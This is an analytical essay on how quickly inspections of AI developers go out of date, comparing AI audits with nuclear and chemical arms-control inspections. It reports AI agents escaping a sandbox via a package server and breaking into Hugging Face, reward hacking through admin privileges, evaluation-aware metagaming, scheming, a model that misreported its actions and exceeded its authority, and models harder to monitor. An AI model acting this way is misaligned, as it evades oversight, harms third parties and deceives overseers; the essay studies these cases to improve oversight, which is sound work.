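Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say that AAL-1 conclusions soon become outdated and reveal little about the company beyond the system examined. The 2026 pilots don't match any one level, because evaluators worked inside the companies with access that in some ways went well beyond AAL-1, but for days or weeks instead of the months that AAL-2 requires.

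Auditors cannot detect undisclosed training runs at AAL-1 or AAL-2. AAL-1 auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors get records of how the company allocated its compute, but the company produces these records itself, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute use largely on trust. At AAL-3, auditors can detect undisclosed runs above an agreed size through compute accounting, the reconciliation of chips and hours mentioned earlier.

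AAL-3 and AAL-4 require a continuing presence, so a single inspection can reach AAL-2 at most. It can support the limit claim or the procedure claim for the runs it examined, but not the completeness claim.

One could object that this follows only from how Brundage and colleagues defined their levels. If every chip had kept a log that nobody could alter, an inspector who came once, at the end of the year, could add up the logs and find any large block of missing hours. That seems right, and it suggests that continuous recording matters more than continuous presence. But someone would have to install the recording equipment before the year began and make sure it covered every chip, and the inspector's conclusion still wouldn't apply to anything after the visit.

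### When a finding should lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose live certificates that would rest on stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model. If a condition failed, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until auditors had looked again. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amendment to its approval.

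Whether a certificate covers later training runs depends largely on which conditions the auditors choose. Every run produces a new model version, so a certificate tied to the version lapses at the next run. One tied to the infrastructure, such as the network filter, can last longer. But if it also requires that the model in training be no more capable than the one the inspectors tested the filter with, it will lapse fairly soon at any company developing more capable models.

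Brundage and colleagues include automatic downgrading in AAL-3, where auditors have monitoring equipment in place. After a one-off inspection, outsiders must again rely on the developer's word that nothing has changed.

The simpler alternative, which Brundage and colleagues also allow, is an expiry date. It works even if nobody reports anything. If the chance of a material change in any month is m, and outsiders want to be at least 90% sure that there has been none, the finding should expire after

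t = ln(0.9) / ln(1 − m) months

That gives about ten and a half months at Halden, where m is 1%, one month in the worked example, where it is 10%, and about nine days at Orrin, where it is 30%. These rates are invented, but the spread suggests that a single expiry date for a whole inspection report makes little sense. The finding about the power supply could reasonably remain valid for a year, while the finding about the configuration file could expire within a week.

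If findings expire on a fixed date, many will lapse while they are still true. Having them lapse when specified conditions change avoids this, but readers may keep relying on an outdated finding if the developer doesn't disclose the change. A report could use both, so that findings expire by the fixed date even if the developer discloses nothing.

### Why pilots are still worth running

A short pilot provides little lasting assurance about a developer, but it has other uses, such as testing the terms of access. These terms must set out what the evaluators may open, what they may take off the premises, and what the company may cut from their report. Charnock and colleagues point out that one-off assessments are easy to set up because neither side commits to a programme. They add that an earlier assessment can resolve problems with permissions and coordination before they delay an urgent investigation.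 A developer that has already hosted evaluators has contracts ready and staff who know whom to contact.

Pilots also find faults, which is what a single visit does best. Inspectors need to find only one hole to show that a monitoring system is flawed, but they would have to try everything to show that it has none. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, with one evaluator on site, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The company can fix each one, and the fix may protect every later run that depends on the same system. Outsiders also learn that the developer's own checks had missed these faults, which remains informative after the repair.

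Finally, a pilot sets a baseline. If the March inspectors record the filter's rules, the number of people who review environments and the share of planted faults those people catch, inspectors who return in September can repeat the measurements and see what has changed. They need the March methods and raw results to do this, since a published verdict that everything was satisfactory would give them almost nothing to compare against.

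## What changes between training runs

In the hypothetical case, inspectors came in March and the training run started in September. Over the same months of 2026, OpenAI trained a research model that later broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI tightened its own security in response. It also released GPT-6 Astra and then shelved the next version. OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of part of this period, so the period is a good test of the premise that nothing material changes after an inspection.

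### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June, OpenAI started reinforcement-learning runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the environments, OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But the agents could install software from an internal package server, which could fetch packages from the internet.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the trouble began with tasks that depended on files the agents couldn't reach. On May 12, one agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 agents were using the server to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation that triggered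 it didn't need to be stopped.

The server crashed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day, but an agent succeeded just after midnight on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for solutions to a cybersecurity test. On July 20, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

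An inspector who tested the rebuilt server on July 6 would have watched it refuse the connections and written an accurate report. That report would have been out of date less than 47 hours after the server came back, without anyone having to reconfigure anything. The agents that set up a new message board on July 8 ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old server was still open, and they kept habits from that training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that contributed to the model, it found that the rate at which agents probed their surroundings for forbidden routes had risen during the run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, had risen sharply, which an inspector tracking only the overall rate would have missed.

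OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, covered many of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Outsiders could therefore have learned almost nothing about July from a June inspection of the monitors, or of the models as customers use them, even if its findings were correct.

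OpenAI writes in its technical report that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once," because gaps open through human error or when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. An inspector who approved each of those changes separately might also miss the gap.

### Changes nobody intended

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. If a task can't be done in the intended way and the grader checks only the outcome, only attempts that bypass the rules score well.

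In one case OpenAI found, the task was to publish a post on a practice social-media site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to change the time, and received the reward. This happened because someone had written a task that didn't match its interface, not because anyone at OpenAI had decided to teach agents to take over the machines they run on.

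Training can quickly make rare rule-breaking common, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 1% of its attempts at a broken task, and each round of training on that task doubles the odds of rule-breaking because it earns the reward. After seven rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, and the agent breaks the rules 56% of the time. In a real run, training on thousands of sound tasks may counteract this, so the effect on the whole model could be much smaller, but a low starting rate gives little assurance that the rate will stay low.

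Errors in the reward itself are at least as much of a problem. A configuration error can let a model's written reasoning affect its reward, and Charnock and colleagues report that this happened at Anthropic in 8% of training episodes. If an inspector had asked about this beforehand, the staff would presumably have said, sincerely, that they didn't do it.

Apollo Research notes that one bad dataset could directly teach a model to game its training. That would be easier to find and fix than a slight pressure in the same direction spread over hundreds of environments. An inspector reading samples has a fair chance of noticing the bad dataset but little chance of noticing the slight pressure.

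OpenAI says that, at the scale of its runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Other developers have had similar problems. Misconfigured test environments gave models at Anthropic and Meta internet access they were not supposed to have, and those models got into other organisations' systems.

An inspection can still help estimate how many future environments will be broken. If inspectors find in March that 0.5% of a developer's environments are broken, and the same team builds the next batch by the same methods, 0.5% is a sensible guess for September too. That would be about 25 of 5,000 new environments. But the inspectors can't know which ones will be broken or what a model will learn from them.

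### Behaviour that comes and goes within one run

A model's behavior can also change within a single run. The rise in o3's remarks about being under evaluation, mentioned earlier, happened between two checkpoints of the same experimental run. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that these remarks went from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples. The run included no safety training, so nobody was teaching the model about tests of its conduct.

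Researchers at OpenAI studied a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody grades or oversees a task. They found that it rose even in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the rise there. Metagaming rose in tests of both ability and conduct, but in the tests of ability the model never explicitly remarked that it was in a test of conduct.

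Apollo and OpenAI found, by altering o3's reasoning, that thinking about being evaluated makes the model less likely to misbehave covertly. If inspectors repeat a test after further training and the score is better, the model may have improved, or it may have become better at recognising the test.

The OpenAI researchers then compared the late checkpoint with the deployed model and found that the later training had improved results on one test and worsened them on another. In a test that pushes the model towards falsifying a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model behaved well for good reasons or had learned to leave the metagaming out of its written reasoning. In a test where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour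 rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Apollo argues that a scheming model passes the tests on the final checkpoint only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave safely and people can't follow its reasoning. Halfway through training, its judgment may still be poor or its reasoning still readable, so evaluators who look then might catch a tendency that is hidden by the end.

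Staff at a developer may notice alarming reasoning during a run, add training examples in which the reasoning looks nicer, and continue. Doing this once may be sensible. If they do it thirty times, they are in effect selecting for a model whose reasoning looks nice, and Apollo argues that this becomes hard to distinguish from training on the reasoning directly. Someone who tests only the last checkpoint can't tell how many of these repairs the developer made.

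Apollo thinks scheming is easier to detect in mid-training but says it is very uncertain about this, and it accepts that scheming might emerge without being detectable at any stage. It also says that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild, and it intends to carry out these assessments itself. The log-falsification result only partly supports this argument, because it shows a warning sign vanishing between two checkpoints but doesn't show that the underlying tendency survived.

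The part with good evidence is still enough for the question of later runs. If a reading taken at one checkpoint can be badly wrong about another checkpoint in the same line of training, it is a poor guide to a model from a different run.

### From one model to the next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By then OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything such models do and write, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before anyone uses it internally. Given these safeguards, an outsider might have expected no problems with the next version.

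On September 28, twenty-five days after the release, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authority without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse in two unnamed safety evaluations.

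The reason is probably that the model had become more persistent. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task gets difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The same tension had appeared in July. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Developers want models to keep trying, but some of these models started looking for a way out of the sandbox as they did so.

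An inspector who examined GPT-6 Astra's honesty in early September would have been wrong to expect the same result from the next version. Confirming that OpenAI tests its models for alignment before release, and acts on the results, would have let an inspector correctly expect it to do so again. The case is evidence that a developer's procedures can stay in place when the properties of its models change. I would not give it too much weight, since the company was under intense scrutiny that month, and a developer like Pell would have shelved the model too.

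Changing the model can also weaken a safeguard that stays the same. Transformer, a publication covering AI, reports from OpenAI's documentation that Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models. Charnock and colleagues cite tests in which Astra was better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it wrote. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might therefore catch less in September than it did in March, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. New architectures could make monitoring harder still if future models reason in a form people can't read. The monitors change as well, and Anthropic has said that it occasionally updates its filters without measuring how much they then miss.

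### People, rules and sites

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. If inspectors had visited in January and again in March, they could have truthfully reported both times that the company followed its policy, even though its promises had changed. An inspection report on the procedure claim should therefore quote the rule the inspectors checked. Otherwise, someone reading the report in September may assume it refers to the rule in force by then.

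The division of work between people and AI also changes. By Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Interviews with the engineers leading the work would have covered nearly all of it in February but missed about a quarter of it in August. Each new version of Claude may also do the work differently, so changing the model can change how the company develops models. Charnock and colleagues note that developers already use models to screen training environments and monitor episodes, and that people review only part of what the models flag.

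Staff assignments also change. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved people to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. These were improvements, but OpenAI made the reassignments in a few weeks and could reverse them when a deadline approaches.

Chips, power and buildings change more slowly, for the reasons given in the previous section. But a developer with several clusters can move a run from an inspected cluster to an uninspected one without building anything.

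### What persists, and what improves

Even a model's behavior can partly carry over from one training run to the next. Apollo and OpenAI trained o4-mini not to break rules covertly, which cut its rate of covert actions from 8.7% to 0.3%. When they then trained it further on other skills, such as coding, the rate rose only to 0.8%, so most of the safety training's effect survived.

Later versions of a model are often better. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The released version schemed half as often as the checkpoint when the prompt gave it no goal, but about equally often when the prompt strongly urged it to pursue one.

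Monitoring at OpenAI also seems to have improved a good deal. In July, agents had been getting onto the internet through the rebuilt server for eleven days before an alert led staff to discover them. On September 20, by Mint's account, a different model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and the monitors flagged it after 15 minutes. Stopping the run took about two and a half more hours. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of those, the new rule wasn't yet working, even though the new monitor was. An inspector who visited in late August could have tested the monitor and read the rule, but could not have checked whether staff would follow it.

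I think outsiders should sometimes give a developer credit for improvements they haven't seen. After a public disaster and expensive repairs, it's reasonable to expect better controls than before. But that expectation comes from the disaster and the repairs, and the old inspection report adds nothing to it. A bad report goes out of date just as a good one does, so it would be unfair to hold a flaw found in March against a developer that fixed it in April.

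### Days, months and years

The lifetimes below are rough judgements based on these cases, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably double or halve most of them.

| What inspectors examined | What makes the finding out of date | Rough lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments, graders and reward settings | A new batch of tasks or an edited file | Days |
| Network isolation, tested against a particular model | A more capable model, or a change in a connected service | Days to weeks |
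| Behaviour of a checkpoint, as a guide to later ones | Further training | Days to weeks |
| Share of bad behaviour that monitors catch | New filters, or a model that reveals less in its reasoning | Weeks to a few months |
| Architecture and training methods | The next generation of models | Months |
| Staff, and the share of work that AI leads | Reorganisation, or a better model | Months |
| Written safety policy | A decision by management | Months, sometimes longer |
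| Power supply and buildings | Construction | A year or more |
| Records of a finished run | Loss or alteration of the records | Many years |

The findings that stay valid longest are the least useful for predicting what a new run will teach a model. A finding about the power supply helps only with the limit claim. Whether the run rewards an agent for breaking out of its sandbox depends on the items in the top rows of the table, which a developer may change several times before the inspectors finish writing their report.

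## Inspection regimes in arms control

Arms inspectors have faced the same difficulty for decades. They can examine a reactor or a missile base, but the state that owns it keeps running it after they leave and may be building another elsewhere. Several of the current inspection rules exist because inspectors following earlier rules gave a clean report on a country with a secret weapons programme.

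The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest record of arms control inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check that nobody has diverted any of it to make bombs. The agency calls this work safeguards.

### What Iraq left out

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and correctly accounted for all the reactor fuel there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites Iraq had never declared.

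Inspectors learned this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the right to look anywhere in the country. That June, one team photographed trucks carrying away parts of the enrichment machines while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Iraq's declaration was mostly correct but far from complete, and at the time the IAEA mainly checked for correctness. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the agency's work had centred on material at declared facilities. After finding undeclared material and activities in some states, it started a programme in 1993 to verify completeness as well. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign.

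A state with the protocol in force tells the agency about parts of its nuclear industry that ordinary safeguards don't reach, such as workshops that make parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which may reveal work that ended years ago. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards, and think these changes altered the philosophy of verification as well as the inspectors' daily work.

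Acquisition path analysis is one part of the new philosophy. The agency identifies every plausible route by which a particular state could get enough material for a bomb, and places checks along each one. For example, a state might divert used reactor fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a secret site. The agency does not assess whether the state wants to do this as part of the analysis. Inspectors of an AI developer could draw up a similar list of routes to an undeclared training run, including a rented cluster, a partner's data centre, and a large job that the scheduler records as something else.

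The agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, if it finds no sign of diversion, of undeclared work at declared facilities, or of undeclared material and activities anywhere in the country. It first did so in 1999. Finding no sign of these is weaker than proving their absence, and the agency reviews the conclusion every year. But a state for which the agency has drawn this conclusion may get fewer inspections at its declared plants. This makes sense because diverted fuel is of little use without a secret plant to process it. If the agency is confident that no such plant exists, it has less reason to worry about each fuel store.

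The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer. If outsiders had good evidence that it had no hidden clusters, they could check its declared runs less often.

### Reconstructing a programme in South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and took them apart before it joined the NPT in 1991. It did not admit this publicly until March 1993. The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the enriched uranium it had ever made.

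International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors in South Africa used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, then compared the result with the declared stock. They interviewed people who had run the weapons programme and examined the remaining weapons components and manufacturing equipment. They also watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but the IAEA took until about 2010 to conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

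South Africa is an encouraging precedent for auditing an AI developer's past, because the inspectors were not there during the weapons program. But it helped that the government had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, and that the plant's operators had kept detailed records. The physics of enrichment also limits how much product a plant can make from a given amount of uranium and separative work, so forged production figures would have had to agree with the feed, the waste and the plant's capacity.

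An AI developer's chip purchases, electricity bills and training logs can also be checked against one another, though less strictly than nuclear records can. If the logs accounted for only half of a cluster's electricity, the developer would need to explain the rest. But the reconstruction of South Africa's nuclear program covered only past activity, and the IAEA still inspects the country.

### Going back again

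In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new methods of verifying missiles eventually made the treaty possible. The treaty used five kinds of inspection because no single kind could resolve every question the two sides had about each other.

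| Inspection | When it took place | What inspectors could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Summer 1988 | Whether the declared missiles were where the other side said they were |
| Elimination | When a side destroyed missiles | Whether those missiles were gone |
| Close-out | After a site stopped handling the missiles | Whether any missiles or related activity remained there |
| Short-notice | Up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years | Whether a declared or former site had gone back to prohibited work |
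| Continuous monitoring | Around the clock at one plant on each side | Whether a prohibited missile was leaving that plant |

By the middle of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. For a short-notice inspection, a team had to give only 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and it named the site after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, which was enough time to hide some papers but not a missile brigade.

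The treaty allowed continuous monitoring because a visit that found only legal missiles could not show what a plant shipped afterward. The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage looked much like that of the SS-20, which the treaty banned. The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate, where they could check anything leaving that was large enough to hold an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

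A large AI data centre is more like the missile plant at Votkinsk than a closed missile base. It runs legitimate jobs all year, and a prohibited job looks like any other from outside. Monitoring the gate at Votkinsk was useful because a missile is too big to leave any other way. A finished model can leave a data centre through a cable, so inspectors would need to monitor the computation itself.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, thirteen years after they began. In 2014, the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of having tested a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, since they covered only sites on an agreed list. But even very thorough checks that one generation of missiles had been destroyed gave no assurance that a later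 government would not build new ones.

### Sampling missiles under New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were usually covered to hide their design.

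Although one missile is a tiny sample, the method worked because the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. A false declaration about any missile at the base therefore carried some risk of being caught every time a team arrived. An auditor who draws random runs from a developer's list, as in the Type 2 reports described earlier, relies on the same uncertainty.

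The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START when the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. In August 2022, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The US State Department later reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2023. Satellites still showed silos and submarines but not how many warheads were on each missile. The treaty expired in February 2026.

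The earlier 328 inspections covered missiles as they were before March 2020. Nobody had shown that the results were wrong, but a crew can put more warheads on a missile without building a new one, so those results could go out of date. Confidence in the number of silos could survive the end of inspections much better, because silos take years to build.

### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

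The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for three kinds of inspection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. They also stay on site while a country destroys its declared weapons, because if they left partway through, they couldn't be sure what happened to the rest. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The host may cover equipment and restrict access to protect secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

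On paper, challenge inspections are the best answer to the Iraqi problem in any of these treaties, but no state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that makes a public accusation risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and retaliation if it has sensitive sites of its own. The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to tell. Anyone who gives AI inspectors a right to visit on suspicion should also work out who will be willing to use it.

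In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Verifying the destruction of declared weapons does not rule out undeclared ones, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy under international supervision. Inspectors correctly verified that this stock was gone, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017, which the Syrian government denied.

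### How quickly a warning must come

The IAEA sets its inspection intervals by estimating how long a state would need to turn enough nuclear material for a bomb into weapon parts, not by judging how trustworthy the state seems.

The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly how much nuclear material a state would need before the possibility of its making a nuclear explosive could no longer be ruled out. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, so it is larger than what ends up in the weapon. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and the agency classes uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched.

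The conversion times below are from the 2022 glossary, and the goals for detecting a diversion are from the IAEA's 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal, or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
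| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Irradiated fuel allows more time because it is intensely radioactive, and a state must separate out the weapons-usable material before it can make a weapon. Low-enriched uranium allows still more because it needs further enrichment.

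The conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has all the factories it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built the rest of the bomb. The agency assumes this of every state unless it has drawn the broader conclusion about that state, in which case it may accept longer intervals between inspections.

Even so, the table contains a compromise, since a state with plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, while the detection goal is a month. The conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly, which gives the inspectors some margin, but perhaps not enough. The agency also accepts that it will miss some diversions. In 2001, it set a "high" chance of detecting one at 90% and a "low" chance at 20%, and it usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

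Iraq tried to exploit the interval between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel at Tuwaitha and make one weapon. IAEA inspectors came that November and found all the fuel in place, because the programme's engineers had not yet started cutting it up. Bombing in January 1991 ended the plan. The November report was accurate about the fuel but gave no indication of what Iraq intended to do with it over the winter.

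An AI inspectorate could set intervals in the same way, based on how long a developer would need to break a limit after the inspectors left. If a rule forbade runs of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the earlier hypothetical run, breaking it would take about 8.3 million chip-hours. A developer would need 347 days with 1,000 of those chips, 35 days with 10,000, and three and a half days with 100,000. Monthly visits would give ample warning about the smallest cluster, barely any about the middle one, and none about the largest.

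The significant quantities in the 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 2001 edition, because the physics of a bomb hasn't changed. But the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers find better methods. One of Harack and colleagues' pessimistic premises is that it may fall quickly. An AI inspectorate still using its 2026 thresholds in 2046 would probably be checking for the wrong thing.

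### Making an old finding last

After inspectors weigh a container of plutonium, they close and seal it so that they don't have to weigh it again every month. When they return, they examine the container, the seal, and the way the seal is attached. If all three are intact, the original measurement still holds.

The IAEA uses seals, cameras and unattended instruments to keep track of nuclear material between inspections, which it calls maintaining continuity of knowledge. The simplest seals are metal or wire devices with unique markings, which an inspector has to destroy to open. Others contain electronics that monitor a loop of optical fibre and record each time it opens or closes. Cameras record places where material has to move, and unattended instruments take measurements such as the radiation from fuel passing through a doorway. Some equipment sends its measurements and data on its own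 condition to Vienna, so the agency learns of a dead battery or attempted tampering before the next visit.

Continuity of knowledge is the best method in arms control for using a single finding to support a conclusion about a later date. The finding holds for as long as seals or cameras maintain an unbroken record. The record also protects against a concealment method listed by the agency, in which a state borrows material from another facility to fill a gap while inspectors are counting. If seals or cameras cover both facilities, the state has to move the borrowed material past them.

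A broken seal doesn't prove that nuclear material is missing, because the seal may have been broken by accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats the break as an anomaly and resolves it by measuring the material again. It also counts unreported changes to a plant's design as possible anomalies, and requires states to update their design information when they plan a relevant modification. Brundage and colleagues' live certificates for AI audits, which lapse when stated conditions change, would need a similar duty to report changes.

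Seals suit things that stay still, so an AI inspector could seal a crate of retired chips or a stored copy of a checkpoint. A cluster that runs around the clock needs something more like the unattended instruments. For steps that are hard to undo, such as welding shut a canister of used fuel, the IAEA has another system that might be worth copying. Software compares the operator's declaration with the instruments' data and notifies the operator when they match and the welding may go ahead. A developer's scheduler could likewise keep a training run from starting until its declaration matched the records.

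### Iran and the broken record

The most elaborate use of continuous monitoring began in Iran. In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to cut its enrichment centrifuges by about two-thirds and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. The IAEA recorded these terms when the deal took effect in January 2016.

Some of the changes were easier to reverse than others. Iran moved many of its surplus centrifuges into a hall at Natanz, its main enrichment site, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. The IAEA (2016) reported that Iran disabled another group more thoroughly by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin. Iran could use the stored machines again if monitoring ended, but the inspectors' finding about the disabled group would remain useful even if they never returned.

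Under the deal, the agency also used electronic instruments to measure enrichment as it happened, and it monitored the production of centrifuge parts. Monitoring the parts addressed what Iran might do later at sites it hadn't yet built. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, and a record of every rotor makes it harder to supply the plant with them.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. In February 2021, Iran stopped the extra monitoring under the deal but agreed to a temporary arrangement. The equipment kept running, and the data stayed in Iran under seal (IAEA, 2022). If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could collect the recordings and fill the gap in their records.

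This arrangement was sensible for two sides that hoped to agree later, and AI developers could use something like it for logs they don't yet want outsiders to read. Its obvious weakness was that inspectors knew a record existed but couldn't see it. By September 2021, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was saying that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly, according to Global Issues' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021). Inspectors still had to service the cameras and change their memory cards, which required Iran's permission.

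In June 2022, Iran had the additional monitoring equipment removed. According to BusinessLIVE's *IAEA warns of ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear deal as Iran removes cameras* (2022), Grossi warned that unless Iran restored some of the monitoring within three to four weeks, the agency would lose the ability to reconstruct Iran's most important nuclear activities. More than 40 cameras from the older, basic safeguards system stayed in place. Inspectors could therefore still measure uranium at declared plants, but they were losing track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

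### What inspectors no longer know

The basic inspection system failed in Iran in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped its inspections as the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Before the attacks, inspectors had been at Iranian facilities nearly every day.

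The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, the day the agency's knowledge of the stock ends. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. At 60%, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The detection goal for this material was one month because it was unirradiated and highly enriched.

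By November 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had not seen Iran's uranium stock for 17 months, and the agency could give no information about its size, composition or location. In its report that month, the agency said it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This does not mean that it had found one. Satellite images from early 2026 had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran kept some of the uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

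The agency also doesn't know the precise location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan shortly before the attacks. Inspectors were due to visit it in June 2025 but had to cancel.

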